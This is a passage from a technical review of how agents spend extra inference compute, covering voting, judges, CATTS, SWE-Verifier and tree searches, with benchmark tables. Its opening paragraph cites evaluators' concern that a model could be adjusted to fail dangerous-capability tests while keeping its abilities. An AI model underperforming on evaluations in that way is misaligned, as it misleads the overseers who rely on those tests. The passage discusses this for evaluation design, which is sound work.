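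Evaluators of dangerous capabilities test such changes because they need to estimate what a model could do with skilled users. METR's guidelines for these evaluations give three reasons. If someone publishes or steals the weights, others can modify the model to make it more capable. Even if the weights are secure, users will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what they will achieve. Finally, a developer could adjust a model to fail the test tasks while keeping most of its underlying abilities, which is harder to hide when the evaluator actively tries to improve the agent's performance. The guidelines list "using more inference-time compute to generate better actions" among the features METR expects developers' own agents to have. METR also suggests adding a safety margin to test results to allow for later improvements, and the 2024 experiment was an attempt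 to estimate how large that margin should be.

### Voting on the next action

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting on agents that operate a web browser. The main agent used the open model gpt-oss-120b. At each step it received the HTML of the current page and issued one of eight commands, such as click, scroll or type.

Before counting votes, the harness has to group equivalent candidates. Two clicks on the same button are easy to match, but it is harder to match two candidates that end the task with the answers "N/A" and "Not found". If the harness counts these separately, a popular action can lose because its votes are split. Lee and colleagues had a language model group candidates that meant the same thing and told it to keep them separate when unsure. On GoBrowse, a set of fairly short and easy web tasks, merging raised the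 success rate from 83.3% to 84.5% with eight candidates per step and from 81.8% to 82.1% with sixteen.

The main tests used two harder benchmarks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on five websites, and a program checks the result. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 real websites, and a language model decides whether the agent succeeded. Online-Mind2Web tasks take about 17 steps on average, compared with 8 to 12 on WebArena-Lite.

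| Candidates per step | WebArena-Lite | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

Voting helped a little on WebArena-Lite, and most of the gain came from the first five candidates. On Online-Mind2Web, every increase in the number of candidates lowered the success rate. Lee and colleagues suspect that votes were still split among actions that were worded differently but meant the same thing. Another possible reason is that extra votes do harm at steps where the model's most common action is wrong, and long tasks on unfamiliar websites probably have more such steps. Each Online-Mind2Web figure comes from a single run, but the decline is steady and large.

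### Calling a judge when the votes are split

Lee and colleagues then replaced the vote with a judge, another call to the same model that read the task, the earlier actions, the current page and the merged candidates, and picked one. With five candidates, the judge did about as well as voting on WebArena-Lite (42.8% compared with 42.4%). On Online-Mind2Web, it raised the success rate from 20.2% with voting to 27.4%, compared with 22.6% for a single sample.

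Adding more judges had mixed results. A majority vote of ten judges raised the success rates to 44.6% and 30.7%, but twenty judges did worse than ten on both benchmarks. A method that rewrote the candidates over several rounds, with up to 80 model calls per step, reached 43.6% on WebArena-Lite, compared with 44.0% for one judge choosing among ten candidates.

The judge sometimes rejected the most common candidate. In one task, the agent had to find meat substitutes in an online grocery shop. Nine of the ten candidates were to scroll down, which was right because the category was further down the page. The judge picked the tenth, a click on "Pantry Staples", and the agent failed.

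To identify such steps, Lee and colleagues used two measures of how far the candidates agree. If p(a) is the share of candidates that propose action a, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

and the margin Δ is the share of the most popular action minus the share of the second most popular. When all the candidates agree, the entropy is 0 and the margin is 1. In the grocery example, the entropy is about 0.33 and the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If five candidates split two, two and one, the entropy is about 1.05 and the margin is 0.

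Lee and colleagues looked at 495 runs in which a judge made every decision. The agent succeeded in 46.9% of the runs where the judge never overruled a strong majority (a margin above 0.7) and in 35.0% of the runs where it did so at least once. Task difficulty may explain some of this difference, since harder tasks tend to take more steps and so give the judge more chances to overrule a majority. Similarly, the judge did 4.4 points worse than a vote on tasks with low average entropy, and 4 to 6 points better on tasks with higher entropy.

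In their method, CATTS (Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling), the harness therefore takes the majority action when the candidates mostly agree and calls the judge only when the entropy of the votes, or one minus the margin, is above a threshold. With five candidates and a threshold of 0.5 on one minus the margin, the judge decides whenever fewer than four candidates agree. The table shows results with five candidates per step, except in the single-sample row.

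| Method | WebArena-Lite | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Judge at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| Judge when entropy is high | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |
| Judge when margin is small | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |

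The last two rows overstate the gain because they report the best of several thresholds. Each score at an individual threshold on WebArena-Lite corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 165, which suggests that it comes from a single run. With five candidates, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 on the margin version should lead to the same decisions, because no split of five votes gives a value between them. Yet the scores were 45.5% and 47.9%, so about two points of the best result look like luck. Averaged over all the thresholds that Lee and colleagues tried, CATTS scored 45.6%, 2.4 points above the best result for voting (43.2%, with ten candidates).

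On Online-Mind2Web, CATTS's gain of 9.4 points over a single sample is probably too large to be luck. Its lead of 4.6 points over a judge at every step is less certain, since it comes from one run of 300 tasks. CATTS also beat voting and a judge at every step with two other models on WebArena-Lite. Qwen3.5-122B scored 40.6% with CATTS, 34.5% with voting and 35.8% with a judge at every step. The gains were much smaller for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which scored 44.0%, 42.2% and 43.2% respectively.

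CATTS uses fewer tokens than voting on WebArena-Lite and slightly more on Online-Mind2Web. It uses about four times as many tokens as a single sample on WebArena-Lite and more than five times as many on Online-Mind2Web, because the harness must draw five candidates at every step to check whether they agree. The extra candidates often add little information. In runs with ten candidates on WebArena-Lite, all ten were the same at about 40% of steps.

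### How much the judge matters

In these experiments, the same model proposed the actions and judged them. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) changed the judge but kept the proposing model fixed as TMAX-9B, a small model trained for command-line work. The tests used TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks. The judge read the task, the history and the candidate actions, but not the reasoning behind them. Every row of the table except the first uses eight candidates per step.

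| Judge | Success |
|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing all eight in one prompt | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing them in pairs | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B fine-tuned to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol, comparing them in pairs | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, comparing all eight in one prompt | 68.0% |

A much stronger judge raised the success rate by 18 points, although TMAX-9B still proposed every action. The small model must therefore often have proposed a better action than the one it would have taken, but it seldom picked that action when judging its own proposals. When the judges compared all the candidates at once, doubling the number of candidates from four to eight raised the success rate by 1.7 points with the weak judge and 3.4 points with the strong one. Each figure rests on about 300 runs, so the differences of a few points between the weaker judges could be partly chance, but the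 18-point gain is too large to be explained that way.

Comparing candidates in pairs helped the small model, but it took many more calls. Eight candidates make 28 pairs, and the judge wrote about 126,000 tokens per run, compared with about 600 when it compared all eight at once. Kang and colleagues also looked at where the fine-tuned judge still disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol. About two thirds of its clear mistakes were about what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment, which executing the command would show.

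Bhandari and colleagues tested larger models with two strong judges, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. With eight candidates per step, the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B rose from 47.5% to 55.2%, averaged over the two judges. For the larger K2-Horizon-375B, it rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates and 76.7% with eight. Two candidates gave about the same results as one.

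Bhandari and colleagues compared the judges' choices with random picks from the same candidates. The judges chose more actions that edited files, installed software or ran tests, and fewer that only read files. They also avoided malformed commands and commands that had already failed, and favoured longer commands that did several things at once. As a result, agents took 40–50% fewer steps. K2-Horizon ran out of context in 4.2% of attempts without a judge and in about 1% or less with one, but it submitted wrong answers about as often with or without one. For Qwen, most of the gain came from fewer wrong submissions.

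The agents wrote 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens in total, despite taking fewer steps. While judging, each judge wrote about as many tokens as the smaller model had needed for the whole task, or more. Each judge also solves more than 80% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks on its own, so anyone who could run the judge would usually do better to give it the task. Bhandari and colleagues describe the method as closer to a thought experiment than a practical approach.

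Choosing among actions can also help without such a gap between the models. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on the TauBench agent tasks rose from 48.7% to 55.7% as the number of candidates per step increased from one to nine. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 49.8% to 54.3%.

### What a second look gains and costs

At any step, let Q(a) be the probability that the agent solves the task if it takes action a now and then samples one action at each later step. The average of Q(a) over the base policy is the agent's chance of success without search. The advantage of an action is its Q(a) minus this average. Bhandari and colleagues prove that choosing among candidates does not lower the success rate if the chosen actions have an average advantage of at least zero in the situations the agent reaches. A judge can therefore make some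 bad choices and still help, as long as its good choices outweigh them.

Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, use the same quantity to measure what a second look at one step could gain:

gain = E[the highest Q among n candidates] − E[Q of one sample]

Suppose the bug-fixing agent from the earlier sections has a 0.5 chance of eventual success after editing again, 0.8 after running the tests and 0.1 after submitting. If it takes a single sampled action, it succeeds 51% of the time on average. If it samples three and always chooses the best, it succeeds 69% of the time, a gain of 18 points. At a routine step, such as deciding which of two relevant files to read first, the chances might be 0.50 and 0.52, so even a perfect judge could gain at most 2 points, and a judge that makes mistakes could easily lose more than that.

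Zou and colleagues also give a formula for the cost of checking a share c of the steps:

C ≈ (1 − z) × {x[1 + αc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)] + c(x + βy)} + cost of deciding which steps to check

Here x and y are the costs of the input and output tokens in an ordinary attempt. The first part in curly brackets is the cost of reading the history for n candidates. This is the full price for the first candidate and a fraction α of it for each later one, because the provider has already processed and cached the same text. The second part is the cost of writing the candidates. The third is the cost of the judge, which reads the history and writes β times as much as the agent would. The fraction by which better choices shorten the attempt is z.

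Zou and colleagues work through a case with three candidates in which input costs four times as much as output, cached text costs a fifth of the full price, and β is 2. If an ordinary attempt costs 1, the formula simplifies to (1 − z)(1 + 1.92c), leaving out the cost of deciding which steps to check. The largest part of the 1.92 is the judge's reading of the history, at 0.8. If the judge checks every step, the agent has to finish in 66% fewer steps to break even, but the largest reduction in their main experiments was 19%. If the judge checks one step in twenty, a 9% reduction is enough.

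### Checking a few steps

SWE-Verifier avoids most of this computation by scoring one proposed action before sampling any others. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gives the action a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, the harness samples alternatives, the same model scores them all, and the agent executes the highest-scoring one. CATTS, by contrast, samples its extra candidates before determining whether a step is contested.

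To train the small model, Zou and colleagues collected 500 successful bug-fixing trajectories from two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step they sampled five alternative actions from models of different strength, dropped near-duplicates, and executed the rest. Given the results, GPT-5.6 then wrote a checklist for the step and scored each action. The small model learned to predict these judgements from the action alone. The best-performing version writes a checklist for the proposed action in one call and scores the action against it in a second.

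The tests used two models to propose actions and covered all of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from Python projects. The table gives the share of bugs fixed, the spread across runs, and the cost relative to the same agent without checking.

| How the harness checks actions | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.47 ± 1.40% | 1.00 | 72.60 ± 0.53% | 1.00 |
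| Every step, same model as judge | 75.27 ± 1.86% | 3.35 | 72.67 ± 0.90% | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained Qwen3.5-4B as judge | 76.40 ± 0.69% | 2.26 | 72.53 ± 0.70% | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 76.93 ± 1.21% | 1.20 | 73.60 ± 0.35% | 1.17 |
| Selected steps, trained SWE-Verifier | 77.20 ± 0.87% | 1.09 | 74.27 ± 1.01% | 1.13 |

Checking every step with the same model tripled or quadrupled the cost and barely changed the results. SWE-Verifier did better on both models. It compared alternatives at only 3.43% of MiniMax's steps and 3.59% of DeepSeek's, or about one or two steps per attempt. Most of MiniMax's gain came without training the small model, though the untrained version flagged almost four times as many steps.

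The gains over no checking are small, at 1.73 points for MiniMax and 1.67 for DeepSeek, or eight or nine bugs out of 500. If the spreads are standard deviations over three runs, as seems likely, the MiniMax gain is about 1.8 times its standard error and the DeepSeek gain about 2.5 times. Neither is clearly outside the noise with so few runs, though it helps that they agree. The DeepSeek result is somewhat better evidence, because Zou and colleagues tuned the threshold for MiniMax on 202 of the same 500 bugs and did not tune it separately for DeepSeek. The cost figures also leave out the small model, although it has to score an action at every step.

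The saving over checking every step is much more certain. Selecting the best of three finished attempts also cost far more, at 3.5 times the ordinary cost for MiniMax and 4.2 times for DeepSeek, and did no better than SWE-Verifier.

### Which steps repay a second look

In a preliminary experiment with MiniMax, Zou and colleagues had another model sort the agent's steps into phases. They checked only one phase at a time, with MiniMax judging five candidate actions at each step in that phase. Without these checks, the agent fixed 75.5% of bugs.

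| Steps checked | Share of steps | Bugs fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Finishing and submitting | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking the finishing steps gave the best result at the lowest cost, while checking at fixed intervals gave no improvement. But each row is a single run, and the best and worst results differ by eight bugs, about as much as repeated runs differ. The costs also leave out the model that sorted the steps. The table is good evidence that checking a few steps can be as useful as checking all of them, but it only weakly supports any conclusion about which phase is best to check.

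Checking the last steps is plausibly useful because the agent cannot fix a mistake after it submits. Zou and colleagues describe four MiniMax runs on the same bug in the astronomy library Astropy, where a parser misread units such as J/m/s/kpc². In all four, the agent found the same repair and regenerated a table file that the parser depends on, and the reported examples then passed. Two runs submitted both files and succeeded. In the other two, the agent removed the new table while tidying up, and the submission failed. The mistake produced no error message, but a judge that compared the submission with the tested version could have caught it.

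Having a judge check the next action also seems worthwhile when an agent is about to repeat a command that has just failed. In Bhandari and colleagues' sample of failed K2-Horizon attempts, a third of those without a judge reran a failed command, compared with 10% of those with one. This mistake is easy to recognise from the history, so even a weak judge might catch it.

In another preliminary test, Zou and colleagues told the agent that a judge would choose among its proposals and asked it for varied alternatives. The share of bugs fixed fell from 75.5% to 70.2% with three alternatives and 69.2% with five, a much larger change than the variation between runs. The agent's work differed most from normal around the point where it usually moves from exploring the code to fixing it. Sampling alternatives without telling the agent avoids this problem.

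A judge can also choose only from the actions the model proposes. In one case that Zou and colleagues analyse, a function had to recognise whether a web address pointed to a repository in Git or Mercurial, two systems for storing code. Two of the five candidate actions rewrote the function. One left an existing fault in place, still treating malformed addresses as Git repositories, and the other would have rejected valid GitHub addresses. The remaining three changed nothing. Zou and colleagues count one of these as the right choice, but it was a script that only repeated a check the agent had run a few steps earlier on the two addresses in the bug report.

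The same limit applies to mistakes the model makes confidently. If all five candidates are the same wrong action, CATTS accepts it without calling the judge. SWE-Verifier can flag the action, because it scores the action itself instead of measuring agreement, but the alternatives will usually repeat the mistake.

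## Tree search in a real or simulated environment

The judges in the previous section had to predict what a proposed action would do, and wrong predictions caused most of the clear mistakes that Kang and colleagues found in their fine-tuned judge. A harness can avoid this by executing each candidate action, recording the result, and then going back to try another. The evaluator then scores the observed result, but the agent has to take many more actions.

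### Best-first search on web pages

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, reported the first tree search to raise agents' success rates on realistic websites. They tested it on WebArena (812 tasks) and VisualWebArena (910 tasks), which run on private copies of shopping, forum, classified-ad and other sites. One task is to find the cheapest red Toyota under $2,000.

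The search keeps a frontier, a list of pages that the agent has reached but not yet scored. It always continues from the page with the highest priority, wherever that page is in the tree.

```
search(start, d, b, c, threshold):
    frontier = [start]
    repeat until the frontier is empty:
        state = the highest-priority state, removed from frontier
        restore state
        score = evaluate(task, pages seen on the way to state)
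        remember state if its score is the best so far
        if score >= threshold or c states have scores: stop
        if state is fewer than d actions from start:
            for each of the b actions the model proposes most often:
                execute the action from state
                add the new page to frontier with priority = score
    return the best state
```

Koh and colleagues set the maximum depth d to 5, the branching factor b to 5 and the search budget c to 20. A full tree of that size has 3,906 states, so the search scores only about one state in 200. To propose actions, the harness samples the model 20 times and keeps the five most frequent actions. To score a page, GPT-4o reads the task and the screenshots so far and judges whether the agent has succeeded (1), is on the right track (0.5) or has failed (0). The score is the average of 20 judgements.

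A new page's initial priority is its parent's score, because scoring the page immediately would require more backtracking through the site. This made-up search for the Toyota uses b = 2 and c = 5.

| Page scored | Score | Frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Home page | 0.50 | Search for "red Toyota" (0.50), open Cars (0.50) |
| Search for "red Toyota" | 0.30 | Open Cars (0.50), two pages from the search results (0.30) |
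| Open Cars | 0.60 | Two pages from Cars (0.60), two from the search results (0.30) |
| Cars, then the top listing | 0.40 | Cars, then filter by price (0.60), four other pages |
| Cars, then filter by price | 0.80 | None needed, since the budget is spent |

The agent then commits to both actions on the path to the best page, opening Cars and filtering by price, and starts a new search from there. If the model proposes the text search most often, an agent that samples only one action would probably have run that search and landed on a page of toy cars.

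To return to an earlier page, the harness resets the site to its initial state and repeats the recorded actions that led there. Koh and colleagues chose this over the browser's back button, which can lose the scroll position and any text already typed. Returning to a page four actions deep therefore takes a reset and four repeated actions.

### What the search gained on the web benchmarks

These results are from 2024, and current models are far stronger. The agents could take at most five actions per task, with or without search.

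| Benchmark | Model | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 10.1% |

Longer attempts don't explain the gain, since GPT-4o without search solved only 19.8% of VisualWebArena tasks when allowed 30 actions. Part of Llama's gain came from using GPT-4o to score the pages it visited. With a weaker open model as evaluator, Llama solved 13.5% of VisualWebArena tasks instead of 16.7%. Other changes to the harness could help much more than search. AgentOccam reached 45.7% on WebArena with a judge and without tree search, mainly by improving what the model reads.

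Koh and colleagues tested the search in more detail on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, which were somewhat easier than average. GPT-4o solved 24.5% without search, 32.0% with a budget of five states and 37.0% with a budget of 20. A search that looked only one action ahead, with five branches, also solved 32.0%, so more than half of the 12.5-point gain came from trying five actions and looking at each result. With 200 tasks, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points.

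The evaluator made a large difference.

| Evaluator | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgement per page | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, a weaker model, average of 20 | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's true reward | 43.5% |

The true reward is 1 when the agent has completed the task and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't distinguish promising unfinished pages from unpromising ones. Search with the true reward still did best, which suggests that recognising success is a large part of what the evaluator needs to do. The result also shows the limit of a better evaluator with these settings, because the search almost certainly never reached a successful state in the other 56.5% of tasks.

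Koh and colleagues also had the agent make several complete attempts and used the same evaluator to pick one. The success rate levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Five attempts use about as much computation as a search with a budget of five, which solved 32.0%, so the success rates of the two methods are hard to tell apart at that size. Tree search showed an advantage at larger budgets. Unlike a new attempt, it can keep a good beginning and change only what follows.

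| Difficulty (actions a person needs) | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (3 or fewer) | 34.2% | 42.3% |
| Medium (4 to 9) | 12.7% | 22.2% |
| Hard (10 or more) | 10.2% | 14.9% |

Across all of VisualWebArena, search added 8 points on easy tasks, 10 on medium ones and 5 on hard ones. The five-action limit made many hard tasks impossible. In one task, the agent had to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, it added one, went back to the home page and got lost. With search, it tried several routes, abandoned those that scored badly and found the second item.

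### Monte Carlo tree search with real observations

Best-first search never revises a score after it learns where a page leads. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, used Monte Carlo tree search, which does. Their method, LATS, repeats six operations:

1. Selection: starting from the root, the harness moves down the tree, choosing the child with the highest value of the formula below, until it reaches a state with no children.
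2. Expansion: the model proposes n actions from that state, usually five. The environment executes each one and returns an observation, which gives n new states.
3. Evaluation: the model reads each new state, including the observation, and scores it from 1 to 10. The harness averages this score with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action.
4. Simulation: the harness continues from the highest-scoring new state, expanding and scoring as before, until the attempt ends.
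5. Backpropagation: the final reward r updates the value of every state on the path. If a state now has N visits, its new value is (V × (N − 1) + r)/N.
6. Reflection: if the attempt failed, the model writes down what went wrong and what to do instead. The harness adds this text to the prompt in later rounds.

The selection formula is

UCT(s) = V(s) + w√(ln N(p) / N(s))

Here V(s) is the state's current value, N(s) is how often the search has visited it, N(p) is how often it has visited the parent, and w is a constant that Zhou and colleagues set to 1. The second term is large for states with few visits. Suppose the parent has 10 visits, child A has a value of 0.6 after seven visits, and child B has a value of 0.4 after two. A scores 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17 and B scores 0.4 + 1.07 = 1.47, so the search chooses B. If B's value stays at 0.4, the search visits B twice before returning to A. Unlike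 AlphaZero's rule, which keeps visit counts close to the base policy, this formula has no term for the model's own probabilities. Those probabilities affect the search through the actions the model proposes and the agreement measure in the evaluation.

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 as an agent that looked up facts on Wikipedia to answer 100 HotpotQA questions. The tree methods had up to 50 attempts at each question.

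| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 32% |
| ReAct, best of 250 attempts | 42% |
| LATS without the model's scores | 37% |
| LATS with depth-first search and pruning | 42% |
| An earlier Monte Carlo tree search method, adapted to use tools | 54% |
| LATS without reflection | 58% |
| LATS | 63% |

The model's scores were the most important part of the search. Without them, only the rewards of finished attempts guided it. The search used about 173,000 tokens for each question it solved.

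### Feedback that a deployed agent would not have

In the HotpotQA test, the environment told the agent whether each answer was correct, and the search stopped at the first correct one. The 63% is therefore the share of questions the agent answered correctly at least once in up to 50 attempts, a form of oracle selection. Comparisons between the tree methods are fair because they all received this feedback, but comparing the 63% with the 32% for a single ReAct attempt is unfair because a deployed agent would not be told whether its answer to a new question was correct.

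The WebShop tests, run in a simulated online shop, have the same problem. After each purchase, the environment compared the product with the hidden specification and returned a reward, and the search then tried again, up to 30 times. A real shop doesn't return a reward, and 30 attempts could place 30 orders. LATS raised the average score, which measures how many of the requested attributes the product had, from 53.8 to 75.9. It raised the share of perfect purchases from 28% to 38% (14 to 19 of 50 tasks), while 30 separate attempts without tree search reached 32%.

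The programming experiments used feedback that a deployed agent could have. The model wrote its own tests, the harness ran each candidate program against them, and the search used the share of passed tests as the reward. The real tests decided only the final score. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% with LATS, compared with 56.9% with ReAct and 68.1% with Reflexion, a method that revises one attempt using written reflections. With GPT-4, LATS solved 92.7% and Reflexion 91.0%, a difference of only about three problems. The search generated up to 40 programs per problem.

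These differences are consistent with a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, which concludes that tree search works best when a program or another reliable check can verify the finished result.

### Searching on a fixed budget

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) removed two advantages that LATS had. Its search receives no feedback on whether an answer is right, and its baseline has the same budget. The tasks were four sets of questions that require several Wikipedia searches. The budget limits successful tool calls and the tokens the model writes. The smallest budget was five calls, with 2,000 tokens for the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b and 1,000 for Qwen3-30B, and the largest was four times as much.

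After each tool call, the same model estimates how much the new observation helped, and the harness adds this estimate to the parent node's value. Models tend to overrate their own work, and scoring only the latest step's contribution is meant to reduce this bias. If the value did not rise, the model proposes a different approach. If it rose, the model continues in the same direction, or writes an answer if the value is above a threshold.

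To decide which state to expand next, the harness picks state i with probability proportional to

V(i)^(1/r)

where r is the share of the budget that remains, for whichever of the two resources is closer to running out. Suppose two branches have values of 0.6 and 0.4. With the full budget, the better one gets 60% of the picks. With half the budget left it gets 69%, and with a tenth left it gets 98%. The search thus spreads out early and concentrates on the best branch near the end.

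The baseline ran complete attempts until the budget ran out and took a majority vote. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over the four sets.

| Model | Vote, smallest budget | Tree, smallest budget | Vote, four times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 19.4% | 33.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9% | 38.6% | 29.3% |

A second experiment tested the parts of the method separately, using gpt-oss-20b and the middle budget. The vote scored 26.8%. A tree that chose which state to expand at random scored 21.5%, because it spread the budget over too many dead ends. Adding the value estimates raised this to 30.9%, and adding the budget rule raised it to 38.8%. Branching alone therefore lowered the score, and the gains came from choosing where to use the budget.

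The comparison may still favour the tree. The budget counts the tokens the model writes but not those it reads, and a tree search resends the history to the model for every proposal and score. If the budget is nearly gone and there is no answer yet, the harness makes the model write one from the best branch. The baseline counts only attempts that finish, so some of the gain at the smallest budget may come from these forced answers.

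Li and colleagues also prove that the search reaches an answer with probability at least 1 − ε if it can make enough expansions. The proof assumes that some path exists on which every step raises the estimated value by a minimum amount. If that path needs K steps and the search picks its next state with probability at least p each time, the required number is

(K + √(2K ln(1/ε)) + 2 ln(1/ε)) / p

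With K = 5, p = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this is about 330 expansions, far more than the largest budget of 20 tool calls. The guarantee also covers only reaching an answer, which may be wrong.

### Restoring a state

All of these methods need a harness that can return to an earlier state. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is easy for many language model tasks, since the harness only has to paste the earlier text back into the prompt. This works when actions only read, such as looking up Wikipedia pages, or when each action is a complete program that runs by itself. But if an action changes something, such as a file, the earlier text no longer matches the current state.

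For code, version control solves most of this problem. Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Search*, applied Monte Carlo tree search to fixing bugs and stored the states of the repository in a tree of commits, as the version-control program Git does. The search could therefore backtrack to an earlier version of the code without repeating the work that produced it. The selection formula is the one in LATS with two more terms:

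V(s, a) + C√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)) + αe^(−β(d−1)) − γ√d

Here d is the depth of the state, and C, α, β and γ are constants. The third term encourages the search to try several approaches near the root, and the last discourages it from going deeper. The search also abandons branches that receive several low scores in a row.

The evaluator returns an explanation with each score, and the model reads it when the search goes back to the parent state and tries again. Without this explanation, the model tended to propose almost the same action. In one run on a bug in the SymPy algebra library, the agent edited the code, its tests passed, and it declared the task finished. The evaluator gave this a low score because the tests had missed some cases. On the next try, the agent wrote tests for those cases, they failed, and it then fixed the bug.

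The evaluator also made mistakes at first. It gave a low score to a step that had found the right file, apparently because nothing had been fixed yet. Separate instructions for judging searches, plans and edits reduced this problem.

The benchmark was SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 bugs. The baseline was the same agent making one attempt without search. Neither version could see the hidden tests that decide whether a bug is fixed.

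| Model | One attempt | SWE-Search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6% | 17.7% |

Antoniades and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 23%, but they appear to have divided each gain by the score with search. Dividing by the baseline, as is usual, gives about 30%. The average gain is 5 percentage points, which is more convincing because all five models improved. But each search could run for up to 100 iterations, and the baseline was not given extra attempts to match. The experiment therefore shows that more computation helped, but not that tree search was the best way to use it. Newer models, such as those Zou and colleagues tested, do far better on similar bugs without search.

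At the end, the harness had up to five candidate fixes. When one of them was correct, choosing the fix with the highest average score along its path gave the correct one 73% of the time. The rate rose to 84% when several copies of the model argued for different fixes in front of a judge.

### Snapshots of a running machine

Commits save files but not running programs, such as a debugger paused halfway through a program or a chip-design tool that has spent a long time loading a circuit. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that if backtracking means saving files and restarting such a tool, the agent either explores fewer alternatives or uses a lot of time and memory. It proposes live forking, in which the harness copies the whole session while the tool is running.

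*DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that saves both the files and the memory of a sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs. It stores only what has changed since the last save, and does so while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so saving adds almost no delay. Restoring an earlier state takes milliseconds, much faster than replaying every action on a website. *Planarian* (2026) lets agents take a snapshot, roll back to one, or fork it into several copies, and covers remote state as well as local files. It also keeps a record of what happened on abandoned branches, so that even a perfect rollback does not erase what the agent learned from its mistake.

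### Irreversible actions and other people

Restoring a snapshot of the agent's own machine cannot recall an email or cancel a payment. Search also makes lasting damage more likely, because it executes many actions that the agent will not finally choose. If 1% of the actions a model proposes do lasting damage, an agent that takes five actions has about a 5% chance of causing some. With the settings that Koh and colleagues used, a single search can execute as many as 95 candidate actions, which raises the chance to about 62%. Their searches ran on private copies of websites, where a reset undid everything.

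Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to predict which actions are destructive, so the harness never expands them, or writing rules that put certain pages off limits. *WebOperator* (2025) describes a system that uses rules of this kind. The system treats scrolling, switching tabs and clicking buttons with labels such as "back" or "search" as safe. It treats an action as probably destructive if it makes the browser send a POST, PUT, DELETE or PATCH request, the types that normally change data on a server.

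After the agent executes a destructive action, WebOperator discards all earlier states and makes the current page the root of a new tree. This stops the search from trying to return to a state that no longer exists, such as a shopping basket that has become an order. Starting a new tree doesn't undo the order, so the harness still has to recognise the most dangerous actions before executing them.

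Other people can also change the environment between two visits. Replaying a list of actions works only if the site responds the same way each time. If somebody posts to a forum while the agent is exploring, the third link on the page becomes the fourth, and the replayed click opens the wrong thread. If another customer buys the last item in stock, a branch that looked successful no longer works. The benchmark sites have no other users, so the results above include none of these failures.

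### Predicting outcomes instead of observing them

If an action can't be undone, the agent can try to predict its result with a world model, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) used one language model with two prompts, one to propose actions and the other to describe the state that each action would lead to. Monte Carlo tree search then runs entirely on these predicted states. The method, Reasoning via Planning, can score a step by the probability the model gave to the action, by how often repeated predictions agree, or by asking the model whether the step is correct.

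The planning test was Blocksworld, in which the agent rearranges blocks into given stacks. On problems that take two, four or six moves, the LLaMA-33B model solved 64% on average with this search and almost none with a chain of thought. With the search, it scored a third higher, in relative terms, than GPT-4 with a chain of thought. Like the Game of 24, though, Blocksworld is unusually easy to search. The harness listed the legal moves from the puzzle's rules and scored each predicted state partly by counting how many goal conditions it met. A short program could also have computed the next state exactly.

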